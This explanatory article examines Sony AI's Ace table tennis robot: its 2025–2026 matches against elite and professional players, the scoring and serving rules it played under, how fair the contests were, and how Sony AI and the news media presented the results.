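# The Matches between Sony AI's Ace Robot and Professional Table Tennis Players

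## Table tennis scoring, levels of play and earlier robots

Ace is a table tennis robot from Sony AI, Sony's artificial intelligence research division. It is a jointed arm on a sliding base that uses camera images to control its own movements, and it played people in Tokyo in three rounds of matches. In April 2025 it won three of five matches against elite players, who are strong competitors but not professionals, and lost both matches against professionals, according to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026), the press release for the study in *Nature*. In December 2025 it beat two elite players and one of two professionals (Sony AI, 2026). Between February and April 2026 it played eight professionals and beat seven of them at least once, according to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026).

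The professional who lost to Ace in December 2025 was Mayuka Taira, a women's singles finalist at the 2019 US Open. A photograph of Taira with the research team and the officials, in Robohub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players*, carries that date. Sony AI announced the result only in April 2026, on the day the *Nature* article appeared, and news outlets such as Fortune, in *Meet Ace, the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (2026), reported the whole story at once. The *Nature* article covers only the April 2025 matches, so it does not include Ace's first win over a professional.

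### Points, games and matches

Two players face each other across a table 2.74 metres long and 1.525 metres wide (Table Tennis England, *The Laws of Table Tennis*, 2026), with a net across the middle. Each point starts with a serve, in which the server tosses the ball up and hits it so that it bounces first on the server's half of the table and then on the receiver's. The players then take turns hitting the ball over the net onto the opponent's half, and the first to fail loses the point.

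The first player to reach 11 points wins the game. If the score reaches 10-10, the international rule, quoted in *game* from Greg's Table Tennis Pages, requires a two-point lead to win. Ace's matches followed Japanese league scoring, under which 11-10 was enough. A match has an odd number of games, so it cannot end in a tie. Ace's matches were the best of three or five games.

Players alternate serves every two points, or every point after 10-10. According to All About Table Tennis' *Rules of Table Tennis*, before 2001 games went to 21 and each player served five times in a row. The alternation matters because the serve is the only stroke a player makes without having to react to anything, so the server can choose the speed, placement and spin to exploit the opponent's weaknesses.

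Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026) timed two players from a Japanese professional league for *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*, the Sony AI paper on how the robot's arm was built. In match rallies, each player hit the ball once every 1.01 seconds on average, and the shortest gap between two strokes by the same player was 0.67 seconds. The ball can travel faster than 20 metres per second and often spends less than a quarter of a second in the air between rackets.

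### Spin

A player can make the ball spin by brushing it with the rubber of the racket while hitting it. Topspin, in which the top of the ball turns forward, pulls the ball down in flight, so a player can hit hard and still land it on the table. It also makes the ball kick forward off the bounce. Underspin (or backspin) turns the other way, keeps the ball up longer and slows it at the bounce. Sidespin curves the ball's path to the left or right. When the ball meets the opponent's racket, topspin makes it climb off the rubber and underspin makes it drop.

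The receiver therefore has to angle the racket to suit the spin before the ball arrives. If the receiver mistakes a heavy underspin serve for topspin, they tilt the racket face forward, which would keep a topspin ball from flying off the far end of the table. The underspin ball instead drops off the racket into the net, and the server wins the point.

Robots can also mistake underspin for topspin. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan et al., 2024) describes a robot from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that had separate routines for returning topspin and underspin serves. A small neural network chose between them based on the motion of the ball and the server's racket just before contact. In tests before the matches, it correctly identified only 40% of underspin serves and classified the rest as topspin, which triggered the wrong routine. The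 researchers saw the same confusion in the matches, and they blame the robot's poor record at returning serves on this and on a safety rule that kept the racket from coming close to the table.

In professional play, the ball's spin can reach 1,000 radians per second, or about 160 turns per second, according to Mukai and colleagues. The robotics lecturer Kartikeya Walia writes that human players read spin largely by intuition, and that it held robots back for a long time (*Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players*, 2026). A robot has to measure or infer the spin, and a small error grows over the flight, the bounce and the contact with the racket. Spin also seems to indicate a human player's level better than speed does. When Sony AI compared its 2026 opponents with those of April 2025, both groups hit the ball about equally fast, but the 2026 professionals put substantially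 more spin on it.

### Elite players, professionals and world rankings

"Elite" is a category of the *Nature* study and has no fixed meaning in the sport. According to Nature Asia, the five elite players of April 2025 each had more than ten years of active experience and trained an average of 20 hours a week. JST's *AI robot developed by "Sony AI" defeats table tennis players* (2026), a report from Japan's science and technology agency, describes the five as players with national tournament experience. The two professionals in that round, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone, played in the Japanese professional league. Sony AI set a higher standard for its 2026 opponents, all of whom had a current or recent world ranking.

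These criteria are based on how much someone trains and where they play, not on strength, so an elite player might beat a low-placed professional. A world ranking is closer to a measure of strength, but it has to be interpreted with some care.

The International Table Tennis Federation (ITTF) has published its ranking lists weekly since 2021, when it introduced a new structure (ETTU's *Fan Zhendong & Chen Meng headline first release* (2021) reported the first of these lists). Players earn points at international tournaments, with more points available at more prestigious events. Only a player's best eight results from the last 12 months count, according to All About Table Tennis' *Table Tennis World Ranking*, and players no longer lose points for a defeat. The ranking therefore reflects recent results at international events. Players who stop entering these events drop down the list and then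 off it, even if they still perform well in a domestic league.

A player's career-best ranking can therefore be far from their current one. Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist in the women's team event, reached fifth place in July 2017 and was 31st in April 2026, the month Ace beat her. Mukai and colleagues mention only her medals and the fifth place when they introduce her. Miyuu Kihara had been 13th in August 2022 and was 26th when Ace played her. Shiomi and Ryuzaki had once been 32nd and 99th and no longer had a ranking, though both still played in Japanese leagues. The ranking rules changed in 2021, so the older figures also come from a different system. A career best shows how well a player could once compete against the world's best, but the current ranking is a better guide to form, provided that the player still travels to tournaments.

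The ITTF ranks men's and women's singles separately and has no way to convert a place on one list into a place on the other. In mid-December 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *ITTF World Ranking*, Wang Chuqin led the men with 9,925 points and Sun Yingsha led the women with 11,600. These totals do not show which of them would win a match, because the two players earned their points against different fields. Likewise, the rankings do not show whether Kihara, 26th among women, is a stronger player than Ono, one of Ace's male opponents, who was 357th among men. Ono was the only one of the eight professionals whom Ace did not beat in a match.

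### Robots before Ace

Accounts of robot table tennis usually start in 1983. Sony AI's project website, *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*, dates the first robot ping-pong competition to that year. D'Ambrosio and colleagues refer more cautiously to a challenge, which the British engineer John Billingsley issued with rules simplified for the technology of the time.

Billingsley's own account supports the cautious version. He had brought to Britain the Micromouse contest, in which small robots find their way through a maze. In *Alternative robotics*, a talk from July 1985, Billingsley (1985) traces the ping-pong idea to a conference in November 1981, where the question was what could follow once the maze had become easy. To be safe, he named a date five years away, and the 1982 contest papers in the archive Robots and Systems list a ping-pong competition for 1986. The programme of the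 Amateur Computer Club's *2nd National ACC Micro-robotics Conference* (1984) shows that in April 1984 he was still giving newcomers ideas on how to start designing a robot player.

The entrants first met in January 1985. They had two bat mechanisms and a vision system between them, and Billingsley reported that nothing really worked. Within two months, a new arm had swiped at a ball on BBC television. Billingsley expected the first serious contest later in 1985, so the date 1983 can refer to the challenge but probably not to any play.

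In November 1988 a New Zealand newspaper wrote that robots could play "within defined limits" and that scientists thought the machines might be unbeatable in perhaps five years (The Press, *Robots take up table tennis* (1988)). Ace first beat a professional 37 years after the article.

For most of the time in between, researchers worked on parts of the game. They built robots that could return a ball, aim it at a target or smash, and later robots that could keep a rally going with a person. In a cooperative rally, the person helps keep the ball in play by hitting it within the robot's reach, at moderate speed and without difficult spin. In a match, the opponent uses placement, speed and spin to hit balls that the robot cannot return.

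The best-known rallying robot is Forpheus, from the Japanese company Omron. It calculates the ball's flight and rebound from physical models and gives its human partner feedback on their play. D'Ambrosio and colleagues credit it with sustained rallies against skilled players across a variety of strokes. Walia, however, counts it among the systems that simplified the game, with controlled ball launchers, limited movement or no treatment of spin, and says that even recent versions work under constrained conditions. Both descriptions can be true, because a robot that can keep up a long rally with a skilled partner who is helping might not manage it if the partner stopped helping. According to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026), Ace also played cooperative rallies, having started by juggling a ball, before it played anyone for points.

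Google DeepMind's 2024 robot was the first to play full competitive games against people it had not played before. It used a commercial industrial arm on two sliding rails. A professional coach sorted 59 volunteers into four levels, and 29 of them came back to play a three-game match each. The robot won 13 of the 29 matches.

| Opponents | Matches the robot won | Points the robot won |
| --- | --- | --- |
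| Beginner | 100% | 72% |
| Intermediate | 55% | 50% |
| Advanced and advanced+ | 0% | 34% |

D'Ambrosio and colleagues conclude that the robot was an intermediate amateur, and the even split of points in the middle row supports this. The robot always won the first game against beginners and intermediates. The researchers suspect this was because people were still getting used to the robot, which some found loud and intimidating. By the second game, the better intermediates had found its weaknesses, above all underspin. The robot returned about half of the balls with some underspin, but its return rate soon fell to zero as the underspin increased.

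These results also depended on changes to the rules:

- The robot could not serve, so the human served every time.
- Nobody could win or lose a point on the serve. The point only counted once the robot had returned the ball.
- Players used a special racket that carried motion-capture lights and had short-pimpled rubber, because the researchers found the smooth rubber of advanced rackets too hard to simulate.
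- A point was replayed if the robot went into a protective stop, or if the ball rose more than about 2 metres above the table and out of the cameras' view.

The second change probably helped the robot a good deal. In a side study with five players, the researchers let the humans win points on their own serves, and the robot won one of the five matches and 43% of the points. Serves accounted for between 23% and 43% of the points it lost, depending on the opponent. Five players are too few for a firm estimate, but the researchers rated the robot's ability to return serves at around beginner level.

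### Humanoid robots in 2026

Ace is bolted to its rails, but much of the other work in 2026 went into two-legged robots. People's Daily Online reported in *中国の人型ロボット、卓球の完全自律対戦を実現* (2026) that on 15 June the Expedition A3, from the Chinese company AgiBot, became the first full-size two-legged humanoid to play table tennis without human control.

In August table tennis joined the programme of the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. Twelve teams competed, each running its own software on the same model of robot, and a team from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence won the final 2-0. Zhang (2026), in *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG*, reports that a robot had about 0.3 seconds to see the ball, predict its path, choose a stroke and swing. Balls that landed close to the net were among the hardest to return, because a robot that stretched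 too far could hit the table or fall over.

In an unscored exhibition at the opening showcase on 22 August, an Expedition A3 robot rallied with the Olympic champion Ding Ning, tracking the ball with ten motion-capture cameras around the table (Global Times, *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning*, 2026).

Humanoids have so far played only modest scored games against people. In *From Hitter to Player*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a Unitree G1, a smaller humanoid, play complete 11-point games against a recreational player, again with an external system to track the ball. Xinhua's video *Can you keep up with this table tennis robot?* (2026) shows an autonomous robot in a contest over three points at a Shanghai trade fair in November. None of these robots had yet played a scored match against anyone as strong as the players Ace faced in April 2025.

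## The rules and conditions of the matches

Sony AI and the journal *Nature* describe the rules of Ace's matches differently. Sony AI wrote in April 2026 that all the matches followed ITTF rules, including those on serving. Nature Asia wrote in the journal's press release, and in its Japanese version, that the April 2025 matches took place under the rules of the Japanese professional league.

Other accounts do not settle which rules applied. JST names the ITTF and cites both Sony AI and the *Nature* article. SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* (2026) refers to standard Japanese competitive rules. The *Nature* abstract, which the blog kottke.org quotes in *This Ping Pong Robot Can Beat Elite Human Players*, refers only to "official competition rules". However, Sony AI has published the score of every game in the 2026 matches, and some of those scores are possible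 under one set of rules but not another.

### ITTF and T.League scoring

Japan's professional league, the T.League, began in 2018. Its rulebook, *規約・規程集* (2021), lists only its departures from the rules of the ITTF and the Japan Table Tennis Association (JTTA). The JTTA's rules cover everything else. A match under T.League rules is therefore played mostly under ordinary rules, which may be why Ace's matches have been described both ways.

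The two codes differ on scoring. Under the ITTF laws, every game starts at 0-0 and requires a two-point lead to win. In the T.League's regular season, the first player to reach 11 wins, even at 11-10, except in the final game of a match, which starts at 6-6 and requires a two-point lead after 10-10. In its play-offs, the league requires a two-point lead in every game.

The 11-10 finish is unique to the T.League. Japan's national sports festival uses the usual two-point margin, according to Saga Prefecture's spectator guide *競技の見方*. The games that ended 11-10 therefore suggest that the organisers borrowed the rule from the T.League.

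| | ITTF laws | T.League regular season, 2021 | Ace's matches in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier games at 10-10 | Two-point lead needed | Next point wins | Next point wins |
| Start of the deciding game | 0-0 | 6-6 | 0-0 |
| Deciding game at 10-10 | Two-point lead needed | Two-point lead needed | Next point wins |
| Length of a singles match | Any odd number of games | Best of five | Best of three |

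The right-hand column comes from the scores Sony AI published in June 2026. They cover 24 matches and 53 games, and no one scored more than 11 points in a game. Four games ended one point apart. Two of them were against Shiomi. Ace lost one 10-11 in February and won the other 11-10 in March. The other two were on 25 March against Igarashi, who was 223rd in the men's world ranking. Under ITTF rules, all four games would have continued.

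The T.League's rules fit better, but not completely. Five of the matches went to a deciding third game. Ace beat Shiomi 11-0 and Kihara 11-5 in two of these games. The T.League starts deciding games at 6-6, so the loser cannot finish with fewer than six points, and these two games must have started at 0-0 instead. Igarashi won another deciding game 11-10, but the T.League would have required a two-point lead.

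Sony AI seems to have applied the league's 11-10 finish to every game and dropped the league's special rules for the last game, so the 2026 matches followed neither code exactly. Careless scorekeeping probably does not explain this, because the matches against Kihara and Igarashi had licensed umpires, who presumably knew the scoring system before play began. The league may have changed its rules since the 2021 rulebook, in which case the matches could have been closer to league rules than they appear.

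Sony AI was probably free to choose its own scoring, because private matches between its robot and invited Japanese players do not obviously count as an international competition. The ITTF's *Regulations for International Competitions* (2026) define that as a competition that may include players from more than one national association. The departure from the laws matters mainly because Sony AI had said there was none.

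### What the scoring changed

Ending a game at 11-10, rather than requiring a two-point lead, slightly favours the weaker player. Suppose the stronger player wins each point with probability 0.55, independently of the other points. From 10-10, the stronger player wins the game 55% of the time if the next point decides it, and about 60% of the time, or 0.55² / (0.55² + 0.45²), if a two-point lead is required.

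Letting a game end at 11-10 also gives an advantage to whoever served first. Each player has served ten times at 10-10, so the player who served first also serves the deciding point. Under ITTF rules, the serve alternates after 10-10 and a player needs a two-point lead to win, which is only possible after both players have served equally often.

These effects applied to both Ace and its opponents, and they probably made little difference to the overall record. Ace won two of the four one-point games and lost two. Each was in a different match, and the opposite result could have changed who won that match. Ace won two of those four matches and lost the other two.

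### What is unknown about 2025

For the April 2025 matches, JST and SlashGear report how many games each side won but not the points in each game, so the same check is impossible on their figures. The game totals still narrow down the format. Ace played seven games in its two matches against professionals. Two best-of-three matches can last at most six games, so at least one match had a longer format, and the T.League's best of five would be consistent with this. The five matches against elite players took 13 games in total. Five best-of-five matches would have taken at least 15, so these matches cannot all have been best of five.

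The length of a match is weak evidence of the rules used, since the ITTF allows any odd number of games. Sony AI gave a better clue when it described the 2026 matches as complying with official competition rules "as in the original Nature publication". The 2026 matches had the 11-10 finish, so the April 2025 matches may well have had it too, as the journal's press release implies. It is unknown whether the April deciding games started at 6-6. The same uncertainty applies to the December 2025 matches, which Sony AI's general statement about ITTF rules also covers.

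### The one-armed serve

Ace can serve with its single arm. Sony AI fitted a cup for the ball at the end of the arm, beside the racket. The arm tosses the ball up out of the cup and then hits it. Google DeepMind's robot could not serve.

The ITTF's service law assumes that the server has two hands. In the 2026 text published by Table Tennis England, the server must:

- start with the ball resting on the open palm of the free hand, which is the hand without the racket, and keep that hand still;
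- throw the ball nearly straight up, without spin, so that it rises at least 16 centimetres, and hit it on the way down;
- keep the ball above the level of the table and behind the end line, and never hide it from the receiver;
- move the free arm out of the space between the ball and the net as soon as the ball is in the air.

Ace has no free hand, so it cannot meet the open-palm requirement, and the requirement to move the free arm does not apply to it. It could meet the others. To prepare for the 2026 matches, Sony AI simulated a range of tosses and looked for serves that would work with all of them. Its posts do not specify the height of the toss or whether the cup puts any spin on the ball.

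One exception in the law might cover Ace. An umpire may relax the requirements if a physical disability prevents a player from meeting them. This wording was in the ITTF's 2025 statutes, so it was also available for that year's matches. Under the ITTF Foundation's rules for a 2025 championship, a player who benefits from the exception still may not deliberately hide the serve or spin the ball during the toss.

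It would be hard to justify applying this exception to Ace, because it exists for people who cannot serve in the normal way, and Sony AI chose to build a robot with one arm. An umpire might still extend the exception to Ace because the practical problem is the same. Neither Sony AI's posts nor the news reports mention any ruling on the serve or any objection from a player. Without such a ruling, Sony AI's statement that the matches met the ITTF's service requirements cannot be literally correct.

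Serving rules were also a problem at a later event, the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026. Wu Fei, an elite ITTF referee and the technical delegate for table tennis at the games, told the Beijing News that some of the robots gripped the ball upright before tossing it, and that there could be no match if referees judged them strictly by the human standard (reprinted in Qianlong, 2026). Wu intended to be strict about whether the ball landed on the table but more lenient about serving technique, as referees are in amateur events.

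In Beijing both sides were robots, so they could benefit equally from this leniency. In Tokyo only Ace needed it, and the serve was one of Ace's strengths. In April 2025 Ace won 16 points directly with its serve against the elite players, who together won 8 with theirs (Sony AI). Receivers may have found the serve harder to read because the toss and the stroke came from the same arm. Hirano, who gave Sony AI a detailed account of playing Ace, did not mention this in the published comments.

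### Umpires and internal assessments

Two umpires from the JTTA judged the games in April 2025, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune. Matches under the ITTF laws normally have two officials, an umpire and an assistant umpire, and either can rule a serve incorrect.

Sony AI's June 2026 post is inconsistent about the umpires. In the main text, Sony AI states that four JTTA-licensed umpires, Yuko Sakagishi, Michiko Yamaguchi, Miho Seki and Sachiko Maeda, officiated "all matches". In a footnote to the results, it marks some matches as internal assessments, meaning they complied with competition rules but had no external umpires. The footnote is more specific, so it is probably correct.

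Of the 24 matches in 2026, 14 were internal assessments, against Nagao, Shiomi, Ono and Okano. The others, against Kihara, Ryuzaki and Igarashi on 25 March and Hirano on 21 April, had external umpires. Ace beat seven professionals, three of whom (Nagao, Shiomi and Okano) lost to it only in internal assessments. Sony AI does not explain who kept the score or judged the serves in the internal assessments.

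There is no sign that the lack of umpires in the internal assessments inflated Ace's results. Ace won 10 of the 14 internal assessments (71%) and seven of the 10 matches with external umpires (70%), though the comparison is rough because the opponents were different. All three of Ono's victories over Ace also came in an internal assessment, and Sony AI published them with the other results.

In its April 2026 press release, Sony AI wrote that Ace had played three new professionals in March and beaten each at least once. This matches only the three opponents of 25 March. Ace had also played Ono on 4 March and lost every match, so the press release evidently left out the internal assessments. The omission makes Ace's record for March look better than it was.

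### The court and the ball

The matches took place at Sony's headquarters in Tokyo, where the company built what the Associated Press called an Olympic-sized court. Project leader Peter Dürr told the agency that the aim was to give the athletes a "level playing field". According to Sony AI, the table and ball met ITTF specifications. ITTF laws require a table 76 centimetres high, a net 15.25 centimetres high, and a matt plastic ball 40 millimetres across and weighing 2.7 grams. In earlier research, according to Nature Asia, robots often played with modified equipment that limited the ball's speed and spin.

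The ball had a printed logo. Ace's cameras tracked it, and the system calculated the ball's spin from the logo's motion. A plain ball would have given the cameras much less to track.

ITTF rules require players to change ends after every game, which evens out any differences in lighting or space between the two sides. This would have been very hard to do with Ace, because its base runs on fixed rails and its cameras have set positions around the court, so the whole installation would have had to move. The opponents presumably stayed on the same side throughout, though Sony AI does not discuss this in its posts. Not changing ends probably had little effect on the results, because the court was purpose-built.

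People who played Ace early in the project wore helmets, pads and glasses. Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, said players could remove some of this gear as the team validated the robot and obtained a safety certification. Sony AI does not name the certifying body or the standard.

### Finding the players

Victas, a table tennis equipment maker, was the project's official athletic partner. Sony AI credits it with recruiting players, collecting and analysing data, helping to set up the experiments and providing "strategic insights". Victas therefore both recruited Ace's opponents and helped Sony AI prepare. According to Sony AI, the professionals who played in 2026 volunteered their time.

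This arrangement is normal for a research project, but it means the opponents were not a random sample of players at their level. This is a greater problem for the elite players than for the professionals, because "elite" covers a wide range of ability and the result depends more on which players Victas recruited. Anyone can look up a professional's world ranking or league record, and Victas has no control over either.

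The opponents also differed in how well they knew the robot. Mizuki Akagawa, one of the elite players in the April 2025 round, had faced Ace before, but both professionals in that round were new to it. None of the eight professionals who played Ace in 2026 had faced it before their first matches that year. Shiomi won one of four matches on the first visit and lost both matches on a second visit 20 days later. One returning player is too little evidence to show whether experience against Ace helps.

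Ace had much more experience with human players than its opponents had with Ace. Yamato Kawamata, a table tennis coach, had been playing against it since late 2023. Before the 2026 matches, Sony AI also trained the robot on shots recorded in the April 2025 matches and in internal assessments against professionals. Professionals usually prepare for a match by studying how their opponent plays, but those facing Ace for the first time had far less to study. A best-of-three match also gave them little time to find the robot's weaknesses.

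### Whether the contest was fair

The best-known objection comes from John Billingsley, a retired professor of mechatronics in Australia who issued the original robot ping-pong challenge. In an email to the Associated Press, he was careful not to dismiss the result, but wrote that the team had "gone at the task mob-handed, and used sledgehammer techniques". "Mob-handed" is British slang for turning up in a large group. He objected that a person with two eyes has little chance against a system that sees everything. He added that true progress comes from contests of this kind.

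The clearest difference between Ace and a human player is the cameras. Nine cameras around the court located the ball for Ace, and three more devices measured its spin. A human player sees the ball from one end of the table and has to judge the spin from the opponent's stroke and the ball's flight. The service law forbids hiding the ball from the receiver because the receiver's view matters so much. Ace saw the ball from several directions at once, so an opponent's body was much less likely to block its view.

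Other robots rely on similar help. According to Global Times, the humanoids that played in Beijing had no cameras of their own and depended entirely on cameras around the table. Billingsley's objection therefore applies to much of robot table tennis, but it matters more for Ace because Sony AI compares the robot with human athletes.

Ace also reacts faster. Sony AI puts the robot's total delay at about 20 milliseconds, compared with roughly 230 for an elite player. In a fast rally, the human delay is close to the ball's entire flight time, so a person must rely largely on prediction to choose a stroke before or just as the opponent hits the ball. Ace can wait until the ball is in the air to choose a stroke, and can still adjust its swing during the flight.

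This makes Ace harder to deceive. A player who disguises a stroke hopes the opponent will commit to the wrong response, but an opponent who has time to wait has less need to guess.

Hirano also found Ace difficult to play because it gave no sign of its state of mind. Against a person, Hirano tries to work out what the opponent expects and then does something else. When ahead, Hirano attacks more, hoping to discourage the opponent further, and when behind, counts on the opponent becoming nervous close to winning. None of this worked against Ace, which simply started again after a mistake. Hirano also found it hard to tell where Ace would hit the ball, because it moved into position early, stopped and then struck. Hirano said the strongest human players also look less busy in this way.

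The lack of body language affects both sides to some extent. Sony AI describes a system that works from the ball's position, speed and spin, and does not mention reading the opponent's posture or mood, so Ace apparently also does without cues that a human player would use. It can manage without them because it measures the ball so quickly and precisely, while Hirano had no comparable substitute.

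Another difference is that human players get tired, whereas a robot does not, although it may overheat or wear out over time. Guilherme Maeda, who leads the design of Ace's serves, says that warm-up, fatigue and confidence can all affect how a human opponent performs. In 2026, several of the professionals played more than one match against Ace on the same day, and Shiomi played four on 26 February.

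On the question of fairness, Spranger said the team had tried to keep Ace's speed and reach comparable to those of a skilled athlete who trains at least 20 hours a week. Spranger told the Associated Press that it would be easy to build a superhuman machine that sucks in the ball and fires it back faster than anyone could return it, but the team wanted Ace to win through decisions, tactics and, to some extent, skill.

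Ace did not win by hitting harder than people can. According to JST, its fastest shot in April 2025 travelled at 16.4 metres per second, while it returned shots of up to 19.6 metres per second. In 2026 its shots were about as fast as the professionals' and had less spin than their heaviest strokes.

Spranger's answer, however, does not address Billingsley's complaint about what the robot can see. Sony AI limited how Ace moves but not how it perceives the ball, and it advertises the result as "superhuman perception". The claim about tactics is also open to question. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, says that most of the learning behind the *Nature* results concerned skill (how to move and strike the ball), and that tactics and strategy still had room for improvement. Much of Ace's advantage in April 2025 therefore probably came more from seeing the ball well, reacting quickly and returning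 it reliably than from tactics.

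## The April 2025 matches reported in Nature

Ace played seven people in April 2025, one match each. Two were professionals, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone, and five were elite players. The journal's press release does not name the elite players, but Sony AI's project website, *Ace Research Project*, briefly profiles Ace's opponents in the 2025 rounds. Five players labelled "elite" have April 2025 in their profiles: Akito Saeki, Riki Abe, Mizuki Akagawa, Miyu Sasaki and Miyuki Igarashi. They are almost certainly the study's elite players, since the number matches. The Igarashi who played Ace in March 2026 is a different person, a professional in the men's world ranking.

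JST says all five players had competed in national tournaments, while SlashGear says they had competed in regional or national championships. Sony AI also mentions "elite university" players, so some of the five were probably students.

Five of the seven players first played Ace in this round: Abe, Sasaki, Igarashi and both professionals. Akagawa had played it before. Saeki's profile mentions the April and December 2025 rounds but does not indicate whether April was the first meeting.

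Akagawa's profile also mentions "assessments" in April 2025, separate from the tournament. Sony AI does not explain what these were, but they may have resembled the internal assessments of 2026. Ace therefore probably played more competitive table tennis that month than the seven matches in the study, and Sony AI has not published the other results.

### Results and format

ScienceAlert's *First Pong, Now Ping Pong* reports that Ace played best-of-three matches against the elite players and best-of-five matches against the professionals. The game totals fit this format and are enough to work out the score of every match, but not which player was in each match.

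| Opponents | Format | Matches Ace won | Games Ace won | Match scores (Ace first) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five elite players | Best of three | 3 of 5 | 7 of 13 | 2-0, 2-1, 2-1, 1-2, 0-2 |
| Two professionals | Best of five | 0 of 2 | 1 of 7 | 1-3, 0-3 |

Ace won seven games against the elite players, six in its three victories and one in the two matches it lost. The elite players won six games, four of them in their two victories and the other two in the three matches they lost. Three of the five matches must therefore have gone to a third game.

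The two professionals won three games each, and Ace won one game across the two matches. Neither match reached a fifth game, so the Japanese league's rule that a deciding game starts at 6-6 cannot have affected them. The rule may have affected the three elite matches that went to a deciding game.

The results against the elite players are close to even. If every match and game had been a coin toss, Ace would have had a 50% chance of winning at least three of the five matches, and the same chance of winning at least seven of the 13 games. The record is weak evidence that Ace was better than these players, but reasonably good evidence that it played at about their level. Google DeepMind's robot, by comparison, had lost every match against advanced amateurs in 2024.

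Ace was clearly weaker than the professionals. They won 70 points to its 48, according to AI Directory's *Sony AI robot Ace beats elite table tennis players*, which summarises a report in the Financial Times. The score is known only from this second-hand account.

These two numbers limit the possible scores of the game Ace won. The professionals won six games and needed at least 11 points in each, or 66 altogether. That leaves at most 4 points for the game they lost, so Ace won it 11-4 or by a wider margin. If games could end at 11-10, as in 2026, no winner scored more than 11 and the score was exactly 11-4. Ace scored 37 points in the six games it lost, or about six per game.

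News reports of the study do not name the professional who lost this game or specify whether it came early in the match. A plausible guess is that it did. Ando and Sone were new to Ace, and Peter Dürr, who leads the project, told Dunham of Reuters that professionals are very good at adapting to an opponent and finding weaknesses. Google DeepMind's robot had also done best in first games.

Ace won 41% of the points in the two professional matches. A player with a 41% chance of winning each point, independently of the others, wins about one game in five, so Ace's one win in seven games is roughly as expected. The 41% may overstate how well Ace generally played, because almost a quarter of its points came from the game it won, which was lopsided. It won 36% of the points in the other six games.

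The best-of-five format also helped the professionals. A player with a one-in-five chance of winning each game wins about 10% of best-of-three matches but about 6% of best-of-five matches. Ace's 2026 matches against professionals were best of three, so comparing match wins between the two rounds slightly favours the later one.

### The Nature article

*Nature* published the study on 22 April 2026 and put it on the cover. The title, *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot*, does not mention professionals, but Dürr and colleagues report both of Ace's losses to professionals in the article. In its June 2026 post about the newer matches, Sony AI wrote that in April 2025 "we were unable to outplay professional players".

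The title's claim that Ace "outplayed" elite players is true of the three it beat, but a 3-2 record is too weak to support that claim about elite players in general.

The *Nature* article's main claim, quoted in Kyodo News' *AI robot beats elite table tennis players*, is that the researchers have shown, "for the first time, to our knowledge", that AI systems can outperform human athletes in interactive games of physical skill. Three victories over strong players are enough to establish that this is possible, even if Ace does not win most of the time or beat the best players.

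The researchers also published a remark by Kinjiro Nakamura, who competed at the 1992 Olympics. After watching Ace play one shot, Nakamura said that no one else could have done it and that it had not seemed possible, but that a human might now be able to do it too. Walia writes that Nakamura made the remark after facing the robot. According to both the journal's press release and the Associated Press, Nakamura was watching, and there is no sign that Nakamura ever played Ace.

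The claims in *Nature*'s accompanying pieces were mostly as limited as the article's. Nature Asia lists a News & Views commentary titled *Robot can beat elite players at table tennis*, and the podcast episode also refers to a robot that can beat elite players. The video has a looser title, *This robot can beat you at table tennis*.

The robot described in the article was already a year old by the time it was published. Sony AI had submitted the manuscript before the December 2025 matches, so the results under review did not include the later victories. In the meantime, according to its June 2026 post, the company wanted to record the first victory over a professional with a world ranking before the original results became public, and it met this goal.

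### Sony AI's announcement

Sony AI's press release of 22 April 2026 gives the results of the *Nature* matches in one section and those of the December and March matches in another. The release is vague about the April 2025 matches against professionals. Sony AI wrote that Ace had won three of five matches against elite players, "along with competitive performances in the remaining matches". The remaining matches were two defeats by elite players and two by professionals, but Sony AI did not state in the release that Ace lost all four.

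The release gives Ace's record against elite players as "three victories in five matches", so readers can work out that it lost two. It lists professionals, the category that included Ando and Sone, among the opponents but gives no score against them. It then reports that Ace beat a professional in December, without mentioning that both professionals in the study had beaten the robot, one of them without losing a game.

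Sony AI's other pages also fail to separate the rounds of matches clearly. In a blog post published the same day, the company described the research on the cover of *Nature* as introducing a system capable of "competing with and beating" elite university and professional players. Ace could beat both by then, but it had not beaten both in the research on the cover. On the project website, under a heading that begins with the article's title, Sony AI reports the victories over elite players and the first victory over a professional in a single sentence, then says "these results" show AI outperforming human experts.

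None of this is false as a description of Ace in April 2026. But only the study had passed peer review, and mentioning the later matches in the same sentence gives their results some of the journal's authority.

### News coverage

Several headlines conflated the rounds of matches or exaggerated the result. Tangermann wrote in *New AI-Powered Robot Can Destroy Human Champions at Ping Pong* that the *Nature* paper described a robot that repeatedly beat elite and professional players. Later in the article, he gives the correct record, including Ace's two losses to professionals, although he calls the matches "games". ClickOnDetroit published the Associated Press story as *A robot is beating human pros at table tennis*. The headline fits the later matches, but the summary below it refers to the new study in *Nature*, in which no professional lost a match.

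Live Science's *Watch an AI-powered table tennis robot beat elite players* has an accurate headline, but introduces the April 2025 matches under the subheading "Beating the pros". *Table tennis playing robot annihilates elite players with 'impossible move'* (Griffiths, 2026) also names the right category of player in its headline, but "annihilates" overstates a record of seven games won and six lost. The "impossible move" presumably comes from Nakamura's remark about a single shot.

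Walia's article explains that Ace lost to both professionals and beat three players below that level, but its headline is *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players*. An editor may have written the headline. Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With—and Beat—Elite Table Tennis Players* also describes the three rounds correctly, but its subheading says the study showed that Ace can match serves with some of the best professionals in the world. Ando and Sone played in a national league, and the study does not compare Ace with the world's best players.

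Another mistake came from confusing games with matches. Bezmalinović wrote in *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players* that Ace had won one of seven matches against professionals in April 2025. Ace had won one of seven games, played across two matches. It first won a match against a professional eight months later.

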